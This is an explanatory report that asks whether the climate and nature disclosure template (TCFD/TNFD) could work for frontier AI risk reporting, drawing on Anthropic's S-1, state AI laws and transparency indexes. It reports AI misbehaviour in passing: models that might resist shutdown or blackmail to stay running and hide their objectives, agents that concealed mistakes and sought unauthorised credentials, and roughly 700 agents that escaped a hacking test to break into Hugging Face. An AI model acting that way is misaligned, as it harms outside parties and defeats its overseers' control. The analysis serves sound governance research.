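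The EU's simplification has cut the number of companies in scope and the amount they have to report. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive originally covered large companies with about 250 employees or more. The revised law covers EU companies only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. A mining company with 600 employees therefore doesn't have to report under the directive, regardless of how much damage it does.

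In May 2026 the European Commission also published draft revisions to the ESRS. According to S&P Global's *ISSB nature disclosures, EU deforestation rule amendments, Australia to streamline sustainability reporting* (2026), the Commission expected them to reduce compulsory datapoints (single figures or statements that a company has to provide) by more than 60%. That figure covers all subjects, so the reduction for biodiversity could be larger or smaller. The Commission published a voluntary standard for companies outside the directive at the same time.

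Another EU law, the deforestation regulation, requires location data more directly. It bars certain goods from the market if they come from recently cleared land, and importers have to supply the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced. A chocolate maker that sells in the EU therefore needs to know where its cocoa comes from, while the TNFD recommends listing value chain locations only "where possible". But the coordinates go to the authorities, not to investors, and the Commission has proposed removing some products, including leather, from the regulation.

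### Quicker to a draft, slower into law

The TNFD reached the international standard setter faster than the TCFD had, but regulators are taking longer to act on nature. The UK was one of the first countries to write the TCFD's recommendations into its rules, which makes it a useful comparison:

| Step | Climate | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Final recommendations | June 2017 | September 2023 |
| ISSB draft | March 2022 | October 2026 |
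| ISSB final text | June 2023, as a standard | Not before 2027, form undecided |
| UK listed companies first have to report or explain | Financial years from January 2021 | Financial years from January 2029 |

The TCFD waited almost five years for an ISSB draft, and the TNFD about three. Much of the difference is because the ISSB didn't exist until more than four years after the TCFD had finished its recommendations. The ISSB then produced a climate draft within five months, but took over two years from the start of its research to produce one for nature.

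In the UK, the gap between recommendations and the first listing rule was about three and a half years for climate and will be more than five for nature. The climate rule referred directly to the TCFD's recommendations, but the 2029 rule will rely on the UK version of IFRS S1, so a company could report on nature without using either the TNFD's recommendations or the Practice Statement.

Regulators are still busy with climate. Singapore and South Korea delayed their climate reporting rules because companies weren't ready, according to Eco-Business' *Half of Asia-Pacific's top firms see nature as a business issue*. The TCFD's success has given nature reporting a standard setter and a familiar structure, but it has also led regulators to put climate ahead of nature.

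## Do the conditions that helped the TNFD hold for frontier AI?

Six conditions made it easier to move the template from climate to nature, and frontier AI clearly lacks two of them. It has about a dozen developers to compare instead of hundreds of reporting organizations, and its risks change too quickly for yearly reports. The other four conditions hold only in part.

| Condition | Nature | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
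|---|---|---|
| Reporters already know the template | Yes, from climate reports | Partly, since some developers are new to public reporting |
| Investors want the information | Many say they do | Unclear |
| There are many reporters to compare | More than 1,000 | About a dozen |
| Outsiders can check the reports | Partly, with maps and satellites | Partly for released models, hardly at all for internal ones |
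| Risks change slowly | Mostly | No |
| The contents are safe to publish | Mostly | Partly |

### Experience with reporting

Most companies that reported on nature added the new material to a climate report they already published. Google, Meta and Amazon could do something similar because they have been reporting to shareholders for years, but other frontier AI developers are only starting. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

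OpenAI is still private. In June it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) gives no date for a listing and says some of the company's plans are "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Because the filing is confidential, the public can't yet read what OpenAI tells investors about risk.

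OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", according to Fortune (2026). Her example was measuring revenue the way the SEC would require. That helps a company prepare for financial reporting, but not for describing the danger its models pose to other people.

Frontier AI reporting is also harder to hand to an existing team. A company's climate staff could learn enough about rivers to write a first nature report, but they are unlikely to know how to test whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. The people who run such tests may never have written for investors.

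Experience with the template may matter less than it seems. Many large American companies publish sustainability reports, but only about 2% of the S&P 500 applied the TNFD's recommendations. Most of the best-known frontier developers are also American.

### What Anthropic tells investors about risk

Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. CBS News and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describe several warnings that few other companies would need:

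- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation.
- Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or pass its flaws on to later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure whether a model behaves as intended "may decline as a result".
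- New models may arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

The list shows that a developer can discuss extreme risks in a document for investors. But its length is weak evidence of openness, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of. Shareholders may sue if it leaves out one that later costs them money. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

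The warnings also resemble the thin nature report from the imaginary drinks company's rival, because none of those listed includes a probability, or a measurement that readers could compare with next year's. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A report under the risk management pillar would need to explain how Anthropic makes those calls and who can overrule them.

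Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI developers, is more critical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats failures to align its models mostly as ordinary business problems. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial results, which gives some support to the last point and shows the financial test in practice.

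### Do investors want to know more?

The warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Buyers may have thought the risk small, or they may have already known about it, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Neither explanation suggests they were waiting for a better risk report. Exame reports that investors worry about how much AI companies spend and whether the spending will pay off.

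Shareholders also have a limited stake in the worst outcomes, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Suppose one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage and a court ordered the company to pay for all of it:

$1.5 trillion ÷ $10 trillion = 15%

Shareholders would lose their entire investment, and other people would still bear at least 85% of the damage. By contrast, a large company's shareholders could pay the full cost of a $100 million oil spill. Investors therefore have less reason to ask about the largest AI risks than about many ordinary environmental ones. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies is an exception, because a disaster on that scale would also reduce the value of its other holdings.

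Investors who want more information can't easily force Anthropic to provide it. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can't outvote either. This is a disadvantage because research on climate reporting found fewer empty promises only where investors pressed particular companies.

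Investors may have more influence through funding than through votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will need to raise more money. OpenAI has been struggling to complete a funding round of up to $20 billion, even after lowering its asking valuation. Investors could make better risk reporting a condition of funding either company. But some of the largest are poorly placed to insist on caution because they are also suppliers. Broadcom, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, which supply computing or chips that Anthropic depends on, all bought its shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

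### A dozen companies and a falling score

The best evidence on what AI developers disclose voluntarily is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that can support many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model.

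| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses and aren't among the leading frontier developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

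The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. Part of this fall probably comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition replaced many indicators, set a higher bar for several others, and scored four companies for the first time, two of which came last. The earlier rise is also doubtful, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out information that had not been public.

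However, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked near the top. Among companies scored in both years, the falls range from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Tougher indicators alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Mistral's fall may also reflect less effort to take part, since it didn't submit a report in 2025 and the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

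Stanford HAI, a university research institute, concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much priority the company gives it, not on industry-wide incentives. That is a poor basis for a voluntary template, because a new chief executive or a lawsuit could be enough to make a company stop disclosing something.

The index covers much more than risk, so it doesn't test the four pillars. But its results show that companies tend to publish test results for their models' abilities and risks with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. They disclose least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect.

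The small number of companies also makes averages fragile. IBM scored 95, and without it the average for the other 12 would be:

(13 × 40.69 − 95) ÷ 12 = 36.2

One company therefore adds more than four points. Removing any one of the 542 organisations in the TNFD's 2025 sample would change the average number of disclosures by less than 0.02. With so few frontier AI developers, researchers also couldn't convincingly compare companies that report with similar ones that don't.

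Having only a few reporting companies has advantages, though. Specialists can read a dozen reports in full, whereas the TNFD needed software to search 1.4 million documents. A regulator can also question a company about each vague answer. The small number makes it harder to measure whether the template works, but is much less of a problem for holding a particular developer to account.

### What outsiders can check

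If the drinks company claims its river is healthy, a sceptic can look up the catchment on a water-stress map or talk to the neighbours. Outsiders can also test an AI model once it is on sale, but they can't test one that the developer uses only internally, or see what data went into training it.

They also struggle to check the tests that developers publish. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test models before release, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

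Two announcements in September 2026 show how much happens out of sight at AI companies. OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the past six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Its models' actions included concealing mistakes, looking for credentials they weren't authorised to have, and uploading files to the public internet. Few outsiders could have noticed if OpenAI had said nothing. In the same week, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time.

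Measurement may also be improving for nature while it gets worse for AI. Satellite mapping and shared metrics are making damage to ecosystems easier to measure, and an ecosystem doesn't change because someone is measuring it. But Anthropic warns investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment could get worse, because a model that hides its objectives can behave well in a test.

Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators could make up for some of this. The company says they will have access to internal systems comparable to those its own risk teams use. This goes further than the TNFD's recommendations, which don't, for example, give outsiders access to a company's water meters. How much it helps readers will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings, including any that Anthropic disagrees with.

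### Yearly reports and weekly changes

A nature report can still be useful after a year because most ecosystems decline over years or decades, but the ranking of AI models can change within days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the frontier changing hands "again" in a week when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares models' abilities.

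A new leading model doesn't necessarily change the risk, since it may be only slightly better than the old one, which people go on using. How developers use their own models is better evidence of a change in risk. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from close to zero in February. "Leads" means that the model takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work.

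Suppose Anthropic had published a yearly report in March 2026 with figures for the end of 2025. It would have put the share at or near zero, and it would still have been the latest report in September, when the true figure was about a quarter. A reader in February 2027 would be relying on a number 14 months old.

A yearly report suits governance fairly well, since board committees, voting rights and the rules for approving a release may stay the same for years. It is least suitable for metrics and for any part of strategy that depends on what the newest model can do, because these would go out of date quickly.

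Financial reporting already happens more than once a year. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and filed an amended version with its third-quarter results on 2 November. A listed developer could update its risk figures on a similar schedule, if it has them. The harder problem, which Anthropic describes in the filing, is that a new model may be ready before anyone has finished evaluating it, and more frequent reporting doesn't speed up the evaluations.

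### What is safe to publish

Nature reports contain a few details that someone could misuse, such as where a rare orchid grows, but a company can usually give a less precise location.

The problem would arise more often in AI reports, and the possible harm is greater. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS, and OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. Publishing the number of flaws is safe, but publishing a list of them would help attackers until Firefox's developers had fixed them. A developer has a similar problem if it discovers a way to make its model ignore a safety rule, because people could use a clear description of the weakness to exploit it.

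These examples affect only part of a report. A developer can say how many flaws it found, how serious they were and how long they took to fix, and publish the details later. It can also describe its board's role without helping an attacker. But developers could use "unsafe to publish" as an excuse, as companies can use "commercially sensitive" for the TNFD's metrics, so someone outside the company would have to check the withheld information for readers.

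### Can the missing conditions be built?

The history of climate reporting is the best reason to think that some of these conditions can hold for frontier AI. Familiarity with the four pillars helped the TNFD, but nobody had experience with them when they were published in 2017, and the TCFD still gained more than 2,600 supporters within about four years. The TNFD also had to build things that nature reporting lacked, including LEAP and a programme of pilot tests.

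The small number of developers could make adoption easier. The TNFD needed support from hundreds of companies before it could claim wide uptake, but an AI template would cover much of the field if five or six companies agreed to use it. Some have already taken steps on their own. When OpenAI published its six incidents, it also published a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting similar ones in future.

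These steps are voluntary, and Scripps News reports that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures. Companies can therefore abandon the steps, as some did with disclosures that had earned them points in the transparency index. Companies may also prefer steps that don't slow them down. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

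The TCFD also had a request from the G20 behind it, and many of the companies in the TNFD's survey faced reporting rules or expected them soon. A private group could not create that pressure by copying the template for AI. The template would also have to adapt to the small number of frontier developers and the speed at which the technology changes, because no taskforce can change either.

### How much can one success prove?

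Climate and nature have a lot in common as reporting subjects. The same large companies report on both, often in the same document, and many of the same investors read the results. The G20 backed both efforts, and the ISSB took up both. Climate change is also one of the causes of nature loss. The template therefore needed little change to move from climate to nature, and the TNFD would probably have had some success even if the template worked for no other risk.

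A simple calculation shows how little a short step proves. Take two hypotheses and, for the sake of the example, give each a 50% chance of being true:

- Broad: the template works for most kinds of risk.
- Narrow: it works only for environmental risks.

Suppose the chance of success with nature was 90% if the broad hypothesis is true and 80% if the narrow one is. After seeing the success, the probability of the broad hypothesis is:

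(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

The success barely changes the odds because it was likely under both hypotheses. These probabilities are invented, but any two that are close together would give a similar result.

Nature reporting had most of the six conditions to some degree, so this single case also can't show which of them mattered. Comparing countries helps a little. South Africa's banks didn't formally adopt the TNFD even though the country had climate reporting and a national support group, so experience and encouragement are apparently not enough by themselves.

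Selection bias may also make the climate template look easier to transfer than it is. People study the TNFD because it produced a finished framework that companies use. If other groups tried to copy the template and gave up early, few people will have heard of them.

The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures, which is adapting the template to people, offers a more distant test. Its May 2026 draft won't be final until 2027, so no company can yet have reported against the finished text. It also faces at least two difficulties that nature reporting mostly avoids:

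- Harm can be profitable for a long time. A factory that poisons its own water supply eventually pays for it, but one that underpays its workers may simply have lower costs. The link from harm to financial risk is weaker, so a report for investors can leave out more.
- Inequality describes a whole society. The drinks company can measure how much it lowers a river, but it would struggle to say how much its wages widen the gap between rich and poor in a country of 50 million people.

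Success here would therefore be stronger evidence about the template. Suppose the template has a 70% chance of success under the broad hypothesis and a 30% chance under the narrow one. If the broad hypothesis starts at a probability of 53%, a success would raise it to 72% and a failure would lower it to 33%.

Even if the inequality taskforce succeeds, much of the question about frontier AI will remain open. It covers a different subject, but it is still writing for large numbers of ordinary companies, whose wages and working conditions rarely change completely within six months. A closer comparison would be a template for a small group of companies whose risks change quickly and are partly secret, such as laboratories that work with dangerous viruses.

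## What would a frontier AI version have to add?

A frontier AI version of the template would need counterparts to most of what the TNFD added to the climate version: an assessment before reporting, an account of where risks arise, disclosure of harm to outsiders, engagement with the people affected, and several metrics instead of a single unit. Existing laws and codes cover parts of this list, but much of the information they produce goes only to regulators.

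### Proposals for AI reporting

The closest proposal comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, sorts ten disclosures under four headings:

| Heading | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight; management's role |
| Strategy | Risks and opportunities, and their effects on the business; impacts on people, society and the environment; stakeholders' views |
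| Impact, risk and opportunity management | Processes for identifying and assessing these issues; policies, actions and resources for managing them |
| Metrics and targets | How the company checks that its approach works; metrics; goals and targets |

This looks a lot like the TNFD's version. It covers impacts as well as risks, extends to suppliers and customers, and has a separate draft method for assessing risk, much as the TNFD's disclosures have LEAP. But the draft never mentions the TNFD, and mentions the TCFD only as a forerunner of the ISSB. The resemblance probably comes from the EU's reporting standards, which have almost the same headings and are the source of key terms in the draft. So it is weak evidence that two groups reached the same additions independently.

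The draft is for any company that develops or uses AI, from hospitals to banks. Its examples of high-risk applications, such as defence, hiring and mental health advice, concern what people do with AI. It has no separate item for what a developer's own models might do during training or testing.

Other proposals borrow less of the structure:

- Witzel and Bhargava (2023), in *AI-Related Risk*, argued for overseeing AI through environmental, social and governance (ESG) methods. Their list of abbreviations includes the TCFD but not the TNFD, whose final recommendations came out a month later.
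- Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, took US cybersecurity rules as their model. They examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the SEC between their regular reports, and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive.
- An advisory committee to the SEC drafted a shorter request in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025), companies would define what they mean by AI and disclose how they deploy it and how their boards oversee it.

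SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objected to the committee's recommendation, asking why the rules should "force conformity" when companies use AI in different ways, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Her objection is weaker for frontier developers, which all do much the same thing, than for companies as different as a bank and a hospital.

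In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) hope AI reporting will follow the same course as climate reporting, from scattered voluntary disclosure to a common framework and then to a legal duty. They cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the UK made them publish their emissions in their annual reports. But that duty dates from 2013, before the TCFD existed, and concerned one number with a common unit, so the finding is better evidence for compulsory measurement than for the four pillars.

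In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Dan Firger, who advises on climate finance, tells investors not to wait for an "AI TCFD". He thinks climate frameworks succeeded only after decades of work on definitions and measurement, and that AI needs the same groundwork in much less time. His firm interviewed dozens of people who had built the climate initiatives, but his article doesn't mention the TNFD, which had to do much of that groundwork for nature.

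None of these proposals appears to build on the TNFD. Applying its additions to frontier AI is therefore mostly a matter of inference.

### The rules that already exist

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies most fully to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. Nine mainly concern how the company assesses and controls risk, and one concerns internal governance. None concerns business strategy, so the law covers about two of the four pillars.

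New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a questionnaire for developers under the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced an international code of conduct for advanced AI.

| Rules | Status | Main contents |
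|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public framework, public report on each new model, confidential reports to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits from January 2028 | Similar documents and a yearly independent audit |
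| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Safety framework and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office |
| OECD questionnaire | Voluntary | Public answers under seven headings, including risk evaluation, security and governance |

The OECD's questionnaire is the closest to the TNFD in legal status, and the answers are public. Saeri and colleagues point out that nobody verifies them.

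### An assessment before the report

AI reports need a counterpart to LEAP because companies can't report risks they have never looked for. Saeri and colleagues searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed when the researchers drew it. Companies may know about risks they don't publish, so we can't tell from these figures how many had looked for each risk.

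A minimum list of risks would make omissions easier to see. Saeri and colleagues recommend a standard set for every company, with further risks matched to its sector and its role in AI. Companies that sign the EU Code have to assess each covered model for four listed risks and look for others. The four are helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

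SB 53 defines which catastrophes count but lets each developer set the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Two developers could get the same test result and disagree about whether it shows danger, so a report would need to state the developer's threshold, as with water stress.

The methods for assessing AI are also less settled than LEAP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and warns that new safety practices often conflict with established risk management. When a model fails to plan a cyberattack, testers may not know whether it lacks the ability or they gave it poor instructions, a problem river surveyors don't have. By analogy with LEAP, a report should therefore describe how hard the testers tried, including how long they spent, which tools the model had and whether they switched off its safeguards.

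### Where the risk arises

The TNFD's priority locations have no direct counterpart in AI, since a reader can learn little about a model's risks from the address of a data centre. The stage at which something could go wrong, from training to customers' use, matters more.

Partnership on AI's draft goes part of the way by suggesting that companies explain where risks concentrate in the value chain, for example in training data or among customers. The inference from the TNFD is that a frontier developer should do the same for the stages inside the company. California's law shows why, because the public learns most about release and least about what comes before it:

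| Stage | Example of a risk | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model learns to hide its objectives | No separate report on a training run |
| Internal use | Agents get around the company's oversight | A confidential summary for the state, normally every three months |
| Testing | Agents break into a system outside the test | No public report, because testing doesn't count as deployment |
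| Release | A model helps someone make a weapon | A public report that summarises the risk assessments |
| Customers' use | A customer's agent steals money | A confidential incident report, if the harm is large enough |

Companies that sign the EU Code start earlier, running lighter evaluations at set points during a model's development so that they don't learn of a danger only when the model is ready to sell. But they send the full results to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

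The most useful part to copy may be the TNFD's rule that companies list sensitive sites even where they have found no material issue. An AI version could require a developer to list every test in which agents had hacking tools and some connection to the outside world, whether or not the developer thought the test was dangerous. Readers could then question the developer's judgement before anything went wrong. No published proposal includes such a rule. The list would need to leave out details that could help an attacker.

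### Harm to outsiders

The TNFD let companies ignore harm that costs them nothing, unless their regulator says otherwise. Frontier AI laws are stricter on this point. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk by the harm a model could do, not by its effect on the developer, so a developer can't leave a risk out of its assessment on the grounds that nobody would be able to sue.

However, the definition covers only an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes a failure that kills 40 people and causes less damage than that. It also excludes 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, which total $2 billion, unless a court treated them as a single incident.

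Listed US companies already describe the risks they face in their annual reports. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that they also describe the risks their products pose to society. Partnership on AI's draft also covers impacts, and suggests ranking them by how many people they affect, how serious they are and whether they can be remedied. But the draft leaves the choice of materiality test to existing rules, so a company that applies only the financial test could omit the same kinds of harm as it can under the TNFD.

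Firger's account of climate finance is an argument against going beyond financial materiality in a report for investors. He thinks that frameworks drifted past it into broader political questions and that this helped provoke the backlash against ESG. An AI template that did the same might lose the support of the investors it was written for.

That is a good reason to separate the two kinds of information, but not to omit one. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a purely financial report is least informative about the largest disasters. Safety laws can require companies to report on harm to others, and securities law can require them to report on their own losses. California's law already works this way, though it needs a lower threshold to cover harms short of catastrophe.

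### Engagement with the people affected

Partnership on AI's draft has a counterpart to the TNFD's Governance C. This counterpart covers which groups a company involved, the main results of involving them, and how their views affected the company's strategy.

Current law requires much less. Under SB 53, a developer has to give the public a way to contact it, and anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The EU Code lists dialogue with affected stakeholders as one of several ways to monitor a model after release. Neither requires a developer to consult anyone before a dangerous test.

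A company that runs a bottling plant can identify the plant's neighbours, but a model released worldwide could harm almost anyone, and nobody can consent on behalf of everyone. The TNFD's practice would therefore have to change more here than for the other additions. A developer could start with especially exposed groups, such as hospitals, power companies and the people who maintain widely used software. It could report which of them it had spoken to and whether they had someone to call in an emergency.

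In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha gives another reason to arrange this in advance. He finds that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. He proposes shared protocols and standing forums like those used in nuclear safety and pandemic planning. Each company bears the cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit, so he expects companies to do too little on their own.

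Employees are another source of information, and they are often better informed than outsiders. California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic risks. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous reporting process, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Employees in Illinois can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no such protections.

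### Several metrics in place of one unit

Firger notes that AI has no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions, a measure that everyone accepts. Partnership on AI goes further and considers many AI impacts unsuited to numbers. Its draft lists possible subjects for metrics, such as incidents, audit results and effects on jobs, but leaves the choice to each company.

A frontier AI list on the model of the TNFD's core metrics might include:

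- the number of serious incidents at each stage, from training to customers' use;
- the time between the start of an incident and its discovery;
- the share of high-risk tests in which an outsider had checked that the model was isolated;
- the share of safety evaluations that outsiders ran or repeated;
- the number of known weaknesses still open after 90 days.

These metrics are inferred from the TNFD, and no law requires the whole set. Readers also need to consider them together. Suppose one developer reports 12 incidents, each found within an hour, and another reports two, each found after three weeks. The second developer's count may be lower only because it missed others.

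Every item on the AI list measures what the company does or notices, so none measures whether a model has the goals its developer intended. The TNFD's core metrics have a similar gap for the condition of ecosystems, and the TNFD left a placeholder there. An AI template should mark its own gap openly in the same way.

Illinois has made a small start on comparability. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers have to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This will make the results easier to collect, but researchers can compare them only if the developers ran similar tests.

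### An example: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, give the main facts. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR adds that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

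Suppose OpenAI had published a report limited to the four pillars at the start of that year. It might have contained these invented entries:

- Governance: a board committee reviews the safety of new models.
- Strategy: a security failure could cost the company customers and lead to lawsuits.
- Risk management: staff test models for hacking ability in isolated environments.
- Metrics and targets: the company tested every major model before release.

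Each entry could have been written in good faith, and none would have led a reader to expect the attack. The risk management entry would have been reassuring, although it described the kind of test in which the break-in began. A later report would probably have mentioned the incident, because by September it had consequences for OpenAI too. The company had paused some training for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, according to Axios.

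The five additions would have brought out more:

| Addition | What it would have brought out |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Before the attack: whether anyone had tried to break the isolation, and what the agents could reach if it failed |
| Stage | Before the attack: that the company ran large hacking tests in which many agents worked at once |
| Harm to outsiders | Afterwards: what the break-in cost Hugging Face and its users |
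| Engagement | Afterwards: when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and whether Hugging Face agrees with its account |
| Several metrics | Afterwards: that about 58% of the agents took part, and that OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to them |

Only the first two could have helped prevent the attack, and only if someone had acted on them. A company that was sure of its isolation might have said so in its assessment without testing that isolation. The others would mainly have helped outsiders judge the damage and the response.

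It isn't clear that existing law required a report either. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers agents that took part in a hacking test and contacted one another without permission.

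If the break-in did count, California's deadline was 4 August, 15 days after discovery. New York's law wasn't yet in force. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe a 72-hour limit, which would have meant 23 July. But they note that New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so a shorter deadline may not help if the incident falls outside them.

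The EU Code is more likely to cover the break-in, because it gives companies five days to tell the regulator, the AI Office, about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. Even if it did, Hugging Face would have had no right to see the report.

### Would other tools work better?

Some people who work on AI safety would put less effort into a disclosure template and more into safety cases, incident reports and audits. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) more broadly questions whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. It calls SB 53 foundational but limited.

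A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and offshore oil regulators rely on them. For the July test, the main claim might have been that the agents couldn't reach any outside system. Supporting claims would have covered each possible way out, backed by the results of attempts to use it. A critic could then have looked for a weak step in the argument, which isn't possible with a general statement like "we test models in isolated environments".

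The EU Code already requires something similar, in that signatories must justify why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. But the value of a safety case depends on how hard people try to disprove it. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, a British inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise and had missed the dangers it should have identified.

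Incident reports describe what actually happened and can arrive within days. According to Partnership on AI's analysis, regulators, insurers, business customers and safety researchers use them widely, but investors use them less. The pattern is almost reversed for SEC filings, which investors use more than safety researchers do. A four-pillar report placed in a securities filing would therefore miss many of the people best able to judge the danger.

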